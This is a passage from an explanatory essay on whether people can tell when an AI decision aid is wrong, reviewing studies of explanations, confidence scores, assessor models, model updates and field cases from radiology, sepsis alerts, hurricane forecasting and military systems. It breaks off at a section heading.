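Trials of these methods measure whether people trust a model more, predict its outputs better, or recognize its errors better, and these outcomes are easy to confuse. Only recognizing errors better helps an operator override the model at the right moments. For example, a doctor who knows that a model always answers "no disease" can predict every output but still can't tell which patients are ill.

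### Explanations

In 2017, DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a four-year programme on explainable AI. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists questions users have about AI systems, including two about the error boundary: "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?"

The programme's researchers ran user studies with about 12,700 participants. Turek, who managed the programme in its later years, lists the main lessons in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only on tasks hard enough that they needed help, and the effort of interpreting explanations could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. Two large experiments found close to the opposite of this last lesson, which would matter most to operators.

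One study in the programme shows why understanding a model may not be enough to judge whether it is right. Radiologists looked at chest images for pneumothorax, in which air escapes from the lung and can make it collapse. An algorithm explained its diagnoses by showing examples it had learned from. The radiologists were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at diagnosing the condition. They evidently understood the algorithm, but someone who isn't sure whether a patient has a pneumothorax can't be sure whether the algorithm is right.

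Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this with very simple models. In four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model multiplied facts about each apartment by fixed amounts and added up the results. Some participants saw the whole formula and others saw only the model's answer. One version of the model used two facts, floor area and number of bathrooms, and the other used eight, but both versions gave the same answers for nearly every apartment.

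Participants who saw the two-fact formula were the best at predicting the model's estimates. But they followed those estimates no more closely than people who saw only the eight-fact version's estimates, even though participants would on average have done better by copying the model.

The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted people from the odd layout. When a note pointed out the layout, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected the model better in an experiment where they first priced every apartment without the model.

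This is some evidence against Rudin's view that operators need readable models, because a two-input formula is about as readable as a model can be. But the participants weren't estate agents, and a professional might have noticed the bathrooms. Rudin also wants readable models so that people can find mistakes in the data, and these experiments didn't test that.

### Why explanations can look better than they are

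Many experiments that favour explanations used an AI that was much better at the task than the participants. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI's help 75%, and the AI alone 87%, so the people it helped would have done better by letting it decide.

When the AI is that much more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them agree with it more often improves their results. If people accept its answer in a random 60% of cases and use their own in the rest, they will be right 72.6% of the time. If an explanation persuades them to accept 70% of its answers, that rises to 76.2%, even though they are no better at spotting its errors. If the AI were right 84% of the time and people 82%, the same change would add only 0.2 percentage points.

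*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore used cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In the study, 1,626 online workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlighting of the words that most influenced the answer.

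On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and people who also saw the highlighted words reached 88%. No kind of explanation made a significant difference on any of the three tasks, even when a researcher had written it by hand.

On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more likely to agree with it whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, explanations helped people when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were obvious to them.

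Participants still liked some of the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the best handwritten explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. Schuff and colleagues similarly found that the format of an explanation changed how predictable a program felt but not how well people predicted it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, a 2024 reanalysis, compared Bansal and Wu's participants with an ideal decision-maker who had the same information and found that the participants had achieved only a small part of the possible improvement.

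People may not notice that an explanation is meaningless. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 people to guess the ages of people in photographs. Most saw a model's guess, and some of these also saw a heat map of the parts of the photograph that had supposedly influenced it. Some maps were genuine, some came from a faulty model that relied on the background, and some were random blobs around the edge.

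People's age estimates were off by an average of 8.4 years when they saw only the model's guess, 8.0 with genuine maps, 8.5 with the faulty model's maps and 8.7 with random ones. None of these differences was significant, and bad maps didn't significantly reduce how closely people followed the model. People rated the genuine maps 5.4 out of 7 for how clear and reasonable they were, and the random ones 4.7. One participant wrote that the model "did a poor job recognizing face or features" but followed it anyway because the ages sounded right.

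Language models can now write fluent explanations, which may be more convincing without being more informative. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the participants who saw only an AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations designed to persuade.

### When people do catch the errors

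*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. Later meta-analyses also suggest that explanations add little to a prediction alone.

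Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. The hotel and bird rows with a 73% accurate AI come from one study that used the same screen layout for both tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews, first study | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Fake hotel reviews, second study | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

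Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than an AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. If so, operators may catch more of a model's errors through their own skill than through any explanation. This would support Bainbridge's worry about operators losing their skills, and would also mean that operators get worse at catching errors as models become better than they are at the task.

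The experiments differed so much that an average could easily hide a benefit in some of them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one in which clinicians who saw explanations did better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, another review, cites a study that found explanations can reduce over-reliance. The study attributed this to people weighing the effort of checking against its benefits.

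That account would explain many of the failures. Solving a large maze takes time, but if an AI draws its route, anyone can see whether the line crosses a wall. Highlighting a word in a beer review doesn't save that kind of effort, because the reader still has to read the review to check the AI's answer. So an explanation probably helps most when it makes the answer easy to check, even if it shows nothing about how the model works.

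### Confidence scores

A confidence score estimates how likely an output is to be right. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, means that for every confidence level c:

P(output is right | confidence = c) = c

The raw scores of neural networks often fail this test. Developers can correct them using cases that the network didn't see in training. If outputs scored at 95% are right only 85% of the time, the corrected software displays 85% instead.

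Calibrated scores can make a big difference with the 90% accurate aid from the earlier example, whose errors the operator couldn't foresee. Suppose the aid gives calibrated confidence scores of 98% on 800 cases and 58% on the other 200. The operator is still right 85% of the time in both groups.

| Aid's confidence | Cases | Aid right | Operator right alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 800 | 784 | 680 |
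| 58% | 200 | 116 | 170 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 900 | 850 |

An operator who follows the aid on the first group and works alone on the second gets 784 + 170 = 954 cases right, compared with 900 for following it every time. That is almost as many as the 955 the same operator got with the less accurate aid whose weak spots were visible. The operator doesn't need to know why the aid's confidence is low, as long as it tends to be lower when the aid is wrong.

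As with aid A, the operator has to be good at the doubtful cases, which here means getting more than 58% of them right.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, encountered this problem in the income-prediction experiment described earlier. Their 72 participants first made their own predictions from census data, then chose between those and the AI's predictions. Participants who saw confidence scores switched to the AI's prediction much more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see the scores switched about equally often at every confidence level.

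The participants' final accuracy still didn't significantly improve. People alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate even on the cases where it was least confident. When it was very confident, people mostly agreed with it already. Some participants knew a person's marital status, the most useful single fact, when the AI didn't, but this made no significant difference.

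Zhang and colleagues also tested explanations that showed how much each fact contributed to a prediction. The explanations didn't improve people's choices of when to switch or their accuracy, but only nine people saw them, so this is weak evidence.

### When the scores are wrong

A confidence score that is calibrated on one mix of cases may not be calibrated on another. Suppose that in testing, 99% of the cases given 98% confidence were ordinary, and the model got 99% of those right. The other 1% came from an unusual camera, and the model got all of them wrong. Overall it was right on 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, of the cases, so the score was calibrated on this mix.

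A new clinic uses the unusual camera for 20% of these cases. The model is now right on only 0.8 × 0.99, or 79%, but the screen still shows 98% because the model hasn't changed. An operator who is right 85% of the time would now do better alone on the cases where the aid seems safest. The clinic could discover this by checking the scores against its own results, but it would need enough cases with known answers. D'Amour and colleagues found a real example of the problem in two eye-disease models, whose calibration was similar on familiar cameras but differed on a new one.

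Confident errors can also damage trust for a long time. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar et al., 2023), people bet up to 10 cents on whether an AI had answered a question correctly. The questions had made-up premises, so people had to rely on the AI's stated confidence. After ten ordinary questions, some participants saw several wrong answers in a row, each with at least 70% confidence. The AI then returned to normal for the rest of the 60 questions.

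| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Earnings from question 19 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% | 207 cents |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% | 188 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% | 193 cents |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% | 158 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% | 147 cents |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% | 118 cents |

Five confident errors by the AI were enough to reduce people's bets for the rest of the game. As the last column shows, people who had seen five errors still bet about a fifth less after question 40 than people who had seen none, even though they could judge the AI's answers almost as well.

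Underconfidence also reduced earnings. People earned 4.2 cents per question after five correct answers with very low confidence, compared with 4.0 cents after five confident errors and 5.2 cents with neither. Their bets fell less after the underconfident answers than after the confident errors.

The damage may be smaller with real tools. In this game, apart from the planted errors, every answer with more than 55% confidence was right. Participants learned a rule with no exceptions and then saw it fail several times in a row. Strictly calibrated scores would have been less informative, and an occasional confident answer would have been wrong from the start. People used to such errors might react less strongly to a few more.

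### Forecasting success with a second model

José Hernández-Orallo, Lexin Zhou and colleagues train separate models, called assessors, on records of which tasks an AI solved and which it failed. An assessor can estimate the AI's chance of success on a new task before the AI attempts it, so an operator can send the task elsewhere without relying on the AI's own confidence or waiting for an answer that may be plausible but wrong.

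In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou and colleagues rated each task on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialised knowledge it demands, which let them measure how quickly an AI's success rate fell as each demand increased. Assessors that used these ratings predicted with about 88% accuracy whether models such as GPT-4o would succeed. They did better than assessors that worked directly from the text of the task, especially on unfamiliar kinds of task. The method doesn't depend on a particular model, although GPT-4o is now well out of date.

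An assessor's accuracy of 88% is hard to interpret without the AI's own success rate. If the AI succeeds on 88% of tasks, an assessor that always predicts success will be right 88% of the time and never warn anyone. Operators need to know how many failures the assessor catches and how many false warnings it gives.

Suppose an AI fails on 50 of 1,000 tasks. An assessor flags 35 of those failures, and also 95 of the 950 successes. The operator checks only the 130 flagged tasks instead of all 1,000. The other 870 contain 15 failures, so the error rate among unchecked tasks falls from 5% to 1.7%. That would greatly help someone reviewing routine code, but a 1.7% error rate is far too high for a system whose failures kill people.

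Assessors also learn from past results, so, like confidence scores, they can fail under distribution shift. And if an agent solves a task in one run and fails it in the next, even a perfect assessor can predict only the probability of success.

### Practice

People can learn an error boundary from experience if it is simple enough, as players of the defect-spotting game did. But most experiments give them little chance to do so. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten gave such feedback in any condition, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed over time.

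So we can't infer much from the disappointing averages about operators who have used a tool for months and seen the results. But more feedback may not be enough, since explanations didn't help Bansal and Wu's participants even though they saw the right answer after every case.

Experience with one task can also mislead people about another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated assistant for three tasks in varying order. It was right 30% of the time about grammar, 60% about travel plans and 90% about pictures. People who rated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher.

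The researchers treat this as a mistake, since a rational user would start afresh on an unrelated task. That seems too strict, because in practice an assistant that does one thing well is often good at others. Some carry-over is sensible, but it becomes a problem when people are slow to correct it, as these participants were.

The researchers compared each change of belief with a standard from probability theory. If someone's current estimate is m, and they hold their initial belief as firmly as if they had already seen n cases, then after the t-th result their estimate should change by:

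(result − m) / (n + t)

where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Someone who starts at 60% with a firmness of 10 cases should drop by 0.6/11, or about 5.5 points, after one failure. The researchers worked out each person's firmness by asking how a single success or failure would change their mind. On average, people's beliefs moved only about half as far as this standard required.

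Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the same problem within question answering. They collected about 19,000 judgements across 79 kinds of task, recording how people changed their expectations of a model on one question after seeing it get another right or wrong. People generalised in consistent ways that the researchers could predict. The researchers then tested language models on the questions people would have chosen to give them.

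When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on those questions. A weak model fails often enough that people use it only where it seems safe. When a stronger one answers difficult questions well, people assume it can handle easier ones, but it may solve a hard physics problem and then get basic arithmetic wrong.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou and colleagues also found that models which had improved on hard questions still made some errors on easy ones, so there was no range of easy questions where people could safely stop checking. Both studies used models that are now old. Current models make fewer such mistakes, but that also gives operators fewer chances to learn where they occur.

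### Updates that undo what operators learned

Whatever operators learn from practice can become outdated when the developer changes the model, as it did for some players of the defect-spotting game. Bansal and colleagues proposed a measure of this risk, the compatibility score. It is the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right:

C = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model gets right)

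An update that raises accuracy from 80% to 85% can have very different scores. In 1,000 cases, the old model gets 800 right. If the new model gets all of those right and 50 more, the score is 1. But it could instead fix all 200 errors and get only 650 of the original 800 right, for a score of 0.81. It would then fail on 150 cases where operators had good reason to trust it.

To see what happens in ordinary training, the researchers trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. The first model in each pair learned from 200 examples and the second from 5,000. The second was always better at ranking cases by risk, but the compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. Real updates may be more compatible, since few developers use 25 times as much data for a new version.

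Developers can train for compatibility directly. Training normally reduces a measure of error, L. The researchers added a second term, D, which counts the new model's error again on every case that the old model got right:

total = L + λD

The number λ sets how heavily training penalises new errors. At first, raising it improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, so a developer could often avoid some of the disruption this way. Further gains in compatibility required larger losses of accuracy.

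The harm a new error does depends partly on whether the operator still checks that kind of prediction. If a doctor double-checks a model's predictions for young patients but has stopped checking those for elderly patients, new errors on young patients will do little harm, while a few on elderly patients could be dangerous. Ideally, a developer would avoid introducing errors in the cases that each operator trusts the model with. That might be possible for a tool used in one hospital, but a developer with thousands of users can't easily find out which cases those are for each of them.

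## What professionals do with models they cannot predict

Updates of this kind have disrupted real workplaces. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) is a study of logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some since its introduction. They had come to trust it despite knowing its imperfections well. But its inconsistencies and its developers' frequent attempts to improve it set that trust back, because the experts found the system harder to understand and control.

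The same experts sometimes overrode correct decisions to protect their colleagues' well-being. Suppose the cheapest plan gives one driver the worst route four days in a row, and on the fourth day the planner changes it. In the company's records, this would look like a person rejecting good advice, even though the planner understood the system and was protecting the driver, whose well-being it didn't consider. Unpredictability explains some of the experts' loss of trust, but not these overrides.

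Unlike laboratory experiments, field studies can't hold a system's accuracy constant while varying its predictability. But they involve people with deadlines, colleagues and responsibility for the result, any of which may affect reliance more than unpredictability does.

### Three hospital departments

Radiology uses AI far more than other parts of medicine, according to Knowable Magazine, and the software now matches or exceeds doctors' performance. The number of radiologists is still growing, so many doctors have to decide what to do with the software's output.

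Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital, observing more than 1,000 diagnoses over ten months. Three departments each used an AI tool, for lung cancer, breast cancer, and bone age, which doctors estimate when a child is growing or maturing slowly. The tools were neural networks with good published results, but their outputs came without explanations. Radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's result, and in all three departments the two usually differed.

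Only the lung radiologists regularly changed their minds. Their tool circled suspicious spots on a CT scan, which shows the body in many thin slices. A radiologist could scroll through neighbouring slices to see whether a spot continued, like a blood vessel, or ended abruptly, like a nodule. They also adjusted the contrast and looked at the patient's older scans. One doctor examined three unexpected marks this way, rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. When the tool failed to load one afternoon, another doctor phoned a technician and put the case aside to wait for it.

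The breast radiologists mostly dismissed their tool's marks after a glance. They each saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each, so an extra 30 seconds per patient would have added at least 50 minutes to the day. The tool often marked spots they had already judged harmless. It couldn't save them work either. One radiologist said that a doctor worried about a spot couldn't skip the biopsy just because the tool had found nothing there.

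In the bone-age department, radiologists compared an X-ray of the child's hand with a textbook containing one standard image for each year of age. The tool gave its answers in years and months, such as "6 years 4 months", and the radiologists had no idea how anyone could be so precise. When they disagreed with it, they could only recheck the X-ray against the textbook, and they usually kept their original answer. Many of these disagreements may not have mattered, since in published tests the tool had matched radiologists' verdicts of "normal" or "abnormal" more than 95% of the time.

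The three tools were about equally opaque, so opacity alone can't explain why only one department used its tool. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the difference depended on whether the tool made doctors more certain, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could consult. Workload seems most important for the breast radiologists, and lack of other evidence for the bone-age radiologists.

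In every department, an unexplained disagreement with the tool still left doctors less sure of their own diagnosis, and the lung radiologists had to spend time resolving it. Responsibility made this worse. One of them pointed out that the doctor remains responsible and asked, "How can you trust the machine that much?" Software could highlight the parts of the X-ray behind each of the bone-age tool's answers, but the hospital hadn't installed it, so nobody knows whether it would have helped.

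A leader of AI research at the hospital thought users would accept unexplained answers if a tool performed well. But two departments had a tool with good published results and rarely used its answers, which is evidence that doctors don't behave this way. It could still be good advice to accept such answers. The researchers didn't have patients' long-term results, so they couldn't tell whether the breast radiologists were ignoring cancers or sparing healthy women unnecessary tests.

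### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. Depending on the case, they also saw an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

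The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists did use the estimates, which narrowed the gap between their own estimates and the AI's by about 18%. This improved their accuracy when the AI's estimate was a confident negative and reduced it when the estimate was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

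Distrust explains little of this. In a survey at the end of the study, only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate, and 13% thought it was unlikely to be helpful in practice. Workload and liability also explain little, because the radiologists had no time limit and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

Agarwal and colleagues instead found two errors of reasoning. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. A simplified version of the researchers' model shows how these errors combine:

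new odds = own odds × Eᵇ

Here E is how strongly the AI's estimate points towards disease, and b is the weight a person gives it. The correct weight is 1.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who has studied a patient's X-ray puts the chance at 20%, or odds of 0.25. The AI's estimate is 50%, or odds of 1, which is nine times the odds for an average patient. Someone who treated the AI as independent evidence would multiply the radiologist's odds by nine and get 2.25, or 69%. But the AI may mostly be responding to a shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account. If it adds only enough new evidence to multiply the odds by 1.5, the right answer is 27%.

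| How the radiologist combines the estimates | Chance of disease |
|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 20% |
| Allows for the overlap and gives full weight | 27% |
| Ignores the overlap and gives half weight (b = ½) | 43% |
| Ignores the overlap and gives full weight | 69% |

A radiologist who makes both errors ends up at 43%, further from the right answer than before seeing the AI's estimate. In this example, giving the AI too little weight reduces the harm from the other error. Agarwal and colleagues show that people who only gave the AI too little weight would still gain from seeing its estimate, though less than they could.

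This makes the lung radiologists' behaviour look wiser. By rechecking the spot the tool had circled, they could find out whether it marked something they had missed. A bare probability for a whole X-ray gives a doctor much less to examine. Opacity may therefore contribute to the second error by hiding how much the two readings overlap, but the experiment didn't vary how much information the AI's output contained, so it can't test this.

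Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment better. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the physician Eric Topol had already argued for separate roles. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Rajpurkar describes the field as "stuck between distrust and dependence".

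### Sepsis alerts that clinicians could check

For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a US hospital where a learned model called TREWS warned them about patients who might have sepsis. Sepsis is a whole-body inflammatory response that damages the organs and often kills.

None of the 20 fully understood the model. Most couldn't say how its logic differed from the logic of the rule-based alarm it had replaced, and some wrongly thought it also compared measurements with fixed thresholds. They didn't expect an explanation of its output for a particular patient to change their decisions. The researchers had expected this lack of understanding to be a barrier.

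The clinicians had other reasons to trust TREWS. They had watched how it behaved with different kinds of patients, heard colleagues or department heads recommend it, and seen how its developers had tested it. They could also examine the patient themselves. After clinicians gave feedback on an early version, the developers made the system wait for a sign of organ damage before it raised an alert, so that a doctor would usually find something to confirm or rule out.

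Over two years at five hospitals, the sepsis alert system TREWS raised 31,591 alerts, and clinicians recorded an evaluation of 89% of them. Most alert systems either get a response to only 6–45% of their alerts or need dedicated staff. A physician quoted in the American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* said clinicians responded more often than in earlier studies because they had come to trust the alerts.

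Clinicians trusted the system even though they confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they evaluated, or about 1.6 false alarms for every real case. Similar rule-based alarms at other hospitals had produced more than four false alarms per real case. Responding made sense even when an alert was probably wrong, because checking it took only a short visit to the patient and missing a real case could result in a death.

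The 89% shows that clinicians were willing to check the alerts, not that they followed them. Doctors said they relied on their own judgement when they disagreed with the system. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that doctors will avoid tools they can't understand. They may not need to understand a tool if checking its alerts takes little enough effort.

This study warrants caution because all the interviews took place at one hospital, with people who already used the system every day, and the researchers' affiliations included Bayesian Health, a company that sells clinical AI. Several clinicians shared Bainbridge's worry about lost skills. One said of colleagues who stop assessing patients for themselves, "I hope that's not true, but I've seen it happen."

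### What forecasters learn from every storm

Forecasters can't check a hurricane forecast against the storm in advance. The US National Hurricane Center has nevertheless used AI models since June 2025 and now ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). The model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

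Forecasters get unusually good feedback. During a storm, the centre issues a new forecast every six hours, and within a few days forecasters can see how far off each model was. All the models forecast the same storm, which makes them easy to compare. Forecasters also see the size and direction of each error, which is more informative than "right" or "wrong". By contrast, a radiologist who dismisses a mark on a mammogram may never learn whether it was cancer.

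The forecasts provide less evidence than their number suggests. A model makes about 40 forecasts of a storm that lasts ten days, but if it misjudges the winds steering the storm at noon, it will probably misjudge them again at six. A season with 15 such storms would provide 600 forecasts but closer to 15 independent tests than to 600. That may be enough to show which model is better on average, but it is little help in predicting how a model will handle a kind of storm that occurs once in 20 years.

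The forecasters also don't simply copy the best model. Michael Lowry reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that, up to September 6 of that season, DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks better than the centre's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. Copying it would have produced better tracks, but forecasters couldn't be sure of this beforehand. They also have good reason not to move the official track with every new model run, because people plan evacuations around it.

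The forecasters may also have been slow to update their opinion of the model, as participants were in Biswas and colleagues' experiment. Those participants' beliefs about the assistant's accuracy were a better predictor of whether they delegated to it than their confidence in themselves. Feedback should gradually correct such beliefs, but we can't tell how much it contributed to the forecasters' acceptance of the model, because the model was also very good.

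### Solutions that fit the controller's style

The simulations with Italian and Swedish air traffic controllers described at the beginning were part of a European project called MAHALO. Its researchers varied how closely the machine's solution matched the controller's own style and how much of its reasoning the machine displayed.

Controllers can usually keep two converging aircraft apart in several safe ways. One controller may habitually turn the aircraft behind, while another prefers to change an altitude. A controller who accepts an unfamiliar solution then has to monitor a plan they wouldn't have made, so rejecting it can be sensible even if it is safe and they fully understand it.

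If Westin and colleagues are right that fuller displays helped controllers notice where the machine's plan differed from the one they preferred, habit explains some of the rejections better than opacity does.

Controllers in the earlier experiment rejected 25% of their own replayed solutions, so even a perfect match wouldn't remove all rejections. If they rejected 35% of a new system's advice, most of those rejections might have occurred even if the system had imitated them perfectly.

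But the more closely a machine imitates a controller's style, the less its advice adds to what the controller already thinks. A controller who took the machine's agreement as independent confirmation would make the same mistake as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study.

### Distrust of drones and faith in Patriot

The best-known evidence that soldiers distrust unmanned systems is weaker than it looks. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes a survey by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia MacDonald of the ground controllers who direct air strikes in support of troops. The controllers tended to prefer aircraft with a pilot on board to drones. Schneider and MacDonald thought this was because controllers believed a pilot in the cockpit had more "skin in the game" and would therefore perform better, although there was no evidence of this. Other military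 personnel disputed the findings and said troops were learning to trust drones.

Whoever is right, the survey provides little evidence about learned models. A person flies these drones remotely, so the controllers were comparing two human pilots, only one of whom was in danger. They might feel the same way about a fully autonomous aircraft, but the survey didn't cover one.

The US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system is an example of the opposite problem, in which operators rely on a system too much. At the start of the Iraq War in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft. They had the final say on whether to fire, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar systems. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

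Patriot followed programmed rules, so it isn't a learned model. But its crews couldn't foresee its errors, and they relied on it when a mistake could kill people on their own side. Habit and training explain this better than any judgement about its reliability. Horowitz and colleagues note that Patriot crews have since trained on scenarios like these.

### Using a model without trusting it

Many software developers use AI heavily without fully trusting it. In a survey published in January 2026 by Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, 96% of developers said they didn't fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar benefits if people worry about unchecked code, and "fully trust" is a demanding standard that a colleague's code might not meet either. Still, the answers show that some developers have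 doubts about AI-written code and don't always check it before using it.

Using an unpredictable model can be reasonable, and whether it is worthwhile depends less on how often it fails than on how early someone catches the failures. Suppose an AI saves a developer an hour on each task, but a quarter of its attempts contain a mistake that takes 40 minutes to find and fix. The developer still saves 50 minutes per task on average. If instead one attempt in ten contained a mistake that reached customers and took ten hours to repair, the average saving would be zero.

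Convenience also affects how much people rely on AI. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who trusted teaching assistants more than AI but asked the AI more often, because it was available at two in the morning and they didn't have to worry about looking stupid. Eight students can't represent the professions, but a junior employee might well avoid asking a senior colleague for fear of looking stupid.

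Leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code, may be the most striking example. Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released, according to Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026). Some think the problem is fixable, while others think training should stop.

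An engineer may trust a model to write a function that automated tests will check, and still doubt that the model would be safe to release to millions of strangers, some of them malicious. Axios's article is about the second kind of trust, so it is weak evidence that the same employees distrust the work they get from the models each day.

### Feedback, stakes and checking

| Who | How soon they learn of errors | Cost of an error | Checking an output before acting | What they did |
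|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung radiologists | Late or never | High | Practical, with many CT images | Regularly used the tool's results |
| Breast radiologists | Late or never | High | Difficult in the time available | Mostly dismissed them |
| Bone-age radiologists | Late or never | Lower | Only with the same X-ray and book | Mostly kept their own answer |
| Clinicians with sepsis alerts | Hours or days | High | Easy, at the bedside | Evaluated most alerts |
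| Hurricane forecasters | Days | High | Only by comparison with other models | Ranked the model among their best tools |
| Patriot crews | Rarely, since combat is rare | Very high | Difficult in the time available | Trusted the system without question |
| Software developers | Minutes to months | Usually low | Often easy, with tests | Used AI despite distrusting it |

The danger of errors does not seem to be the main reason people held back. The Patriot crews were generally more willing to rely on their system than the bone-age radiologists were to rely on their tool, even though the Patriot system's errors were more dangerous. High stakes can discourage people from following a machine, but they can also encourage people to respond to its warnings, as they did with sepsis.

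Ease of checking fits the hospital cases much better. The lung radiologists and the clinicians with sepsis alerts could compare the machine's output with other evidence, and they used it. The breast and bone-age radiologists had too little time or evidence to check the output, and they mostly didn't use it. The hurricane forecasters couldn't check a forecast directly, but they had a good record of past ones.

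The Patriot crews had neither easy checks nor frequent feedback, yet they trusted their system much more than the breast radiologists trusted theirs, possibly because the radiologists had already formed an opinion when they saw the tool's. They could ignore the tool and still have an answer, while a missile crew may have little to go on except what the system displays. People who can't check a machine may tend to ignore it if they have their own answer and obey it if they don't, and neither is a very intelligent way to use it.

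This explanation fits a handful of cases after the fact, and the cases differ in many other ways. The researchers usually couldn't measure how accurate each tool was in daily use, so some of the differences may come from the quality of the tools.

Sepsis alerts offer a more direct way to test the role of checking. TREWS could warn clinicians before a patient showed visible symptoms, but they would then have nothing to confirm at the bedside. Henry and colleagues expect that clinicians might reject such alerts and lose trust in the system. Asked what would persuade them to act on one, clinicians mentioned clinical trial evidence, or the experience of dismissing an alert and later finding that the patient had sepsis. A hospital that didn't know which timing was better for patients could vary it at random and see whether the same clinicians still responded to the same model when they couldn't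 check its alerts.

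## How a safety-critical system can be approved when its model is unpredictable

An automatic brake has to work within half a second, which is too little time for anyone to check its output the way clinicians can check a sepsis alert at the bedside. A regulator or safety engineer therefore has to decide beforehand whether such a system is safe enough, using evidence that doesn't depend on an operator catching its errors.

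Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI detects people and brakes before a collision. A worker steps out from behind a stack of boxes, but the AI doesn't recognise them as a person, so the brake never engages. Nobody can tell whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. An approval process has to make accidents like this extremely rare.

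### Requirements that no code implements

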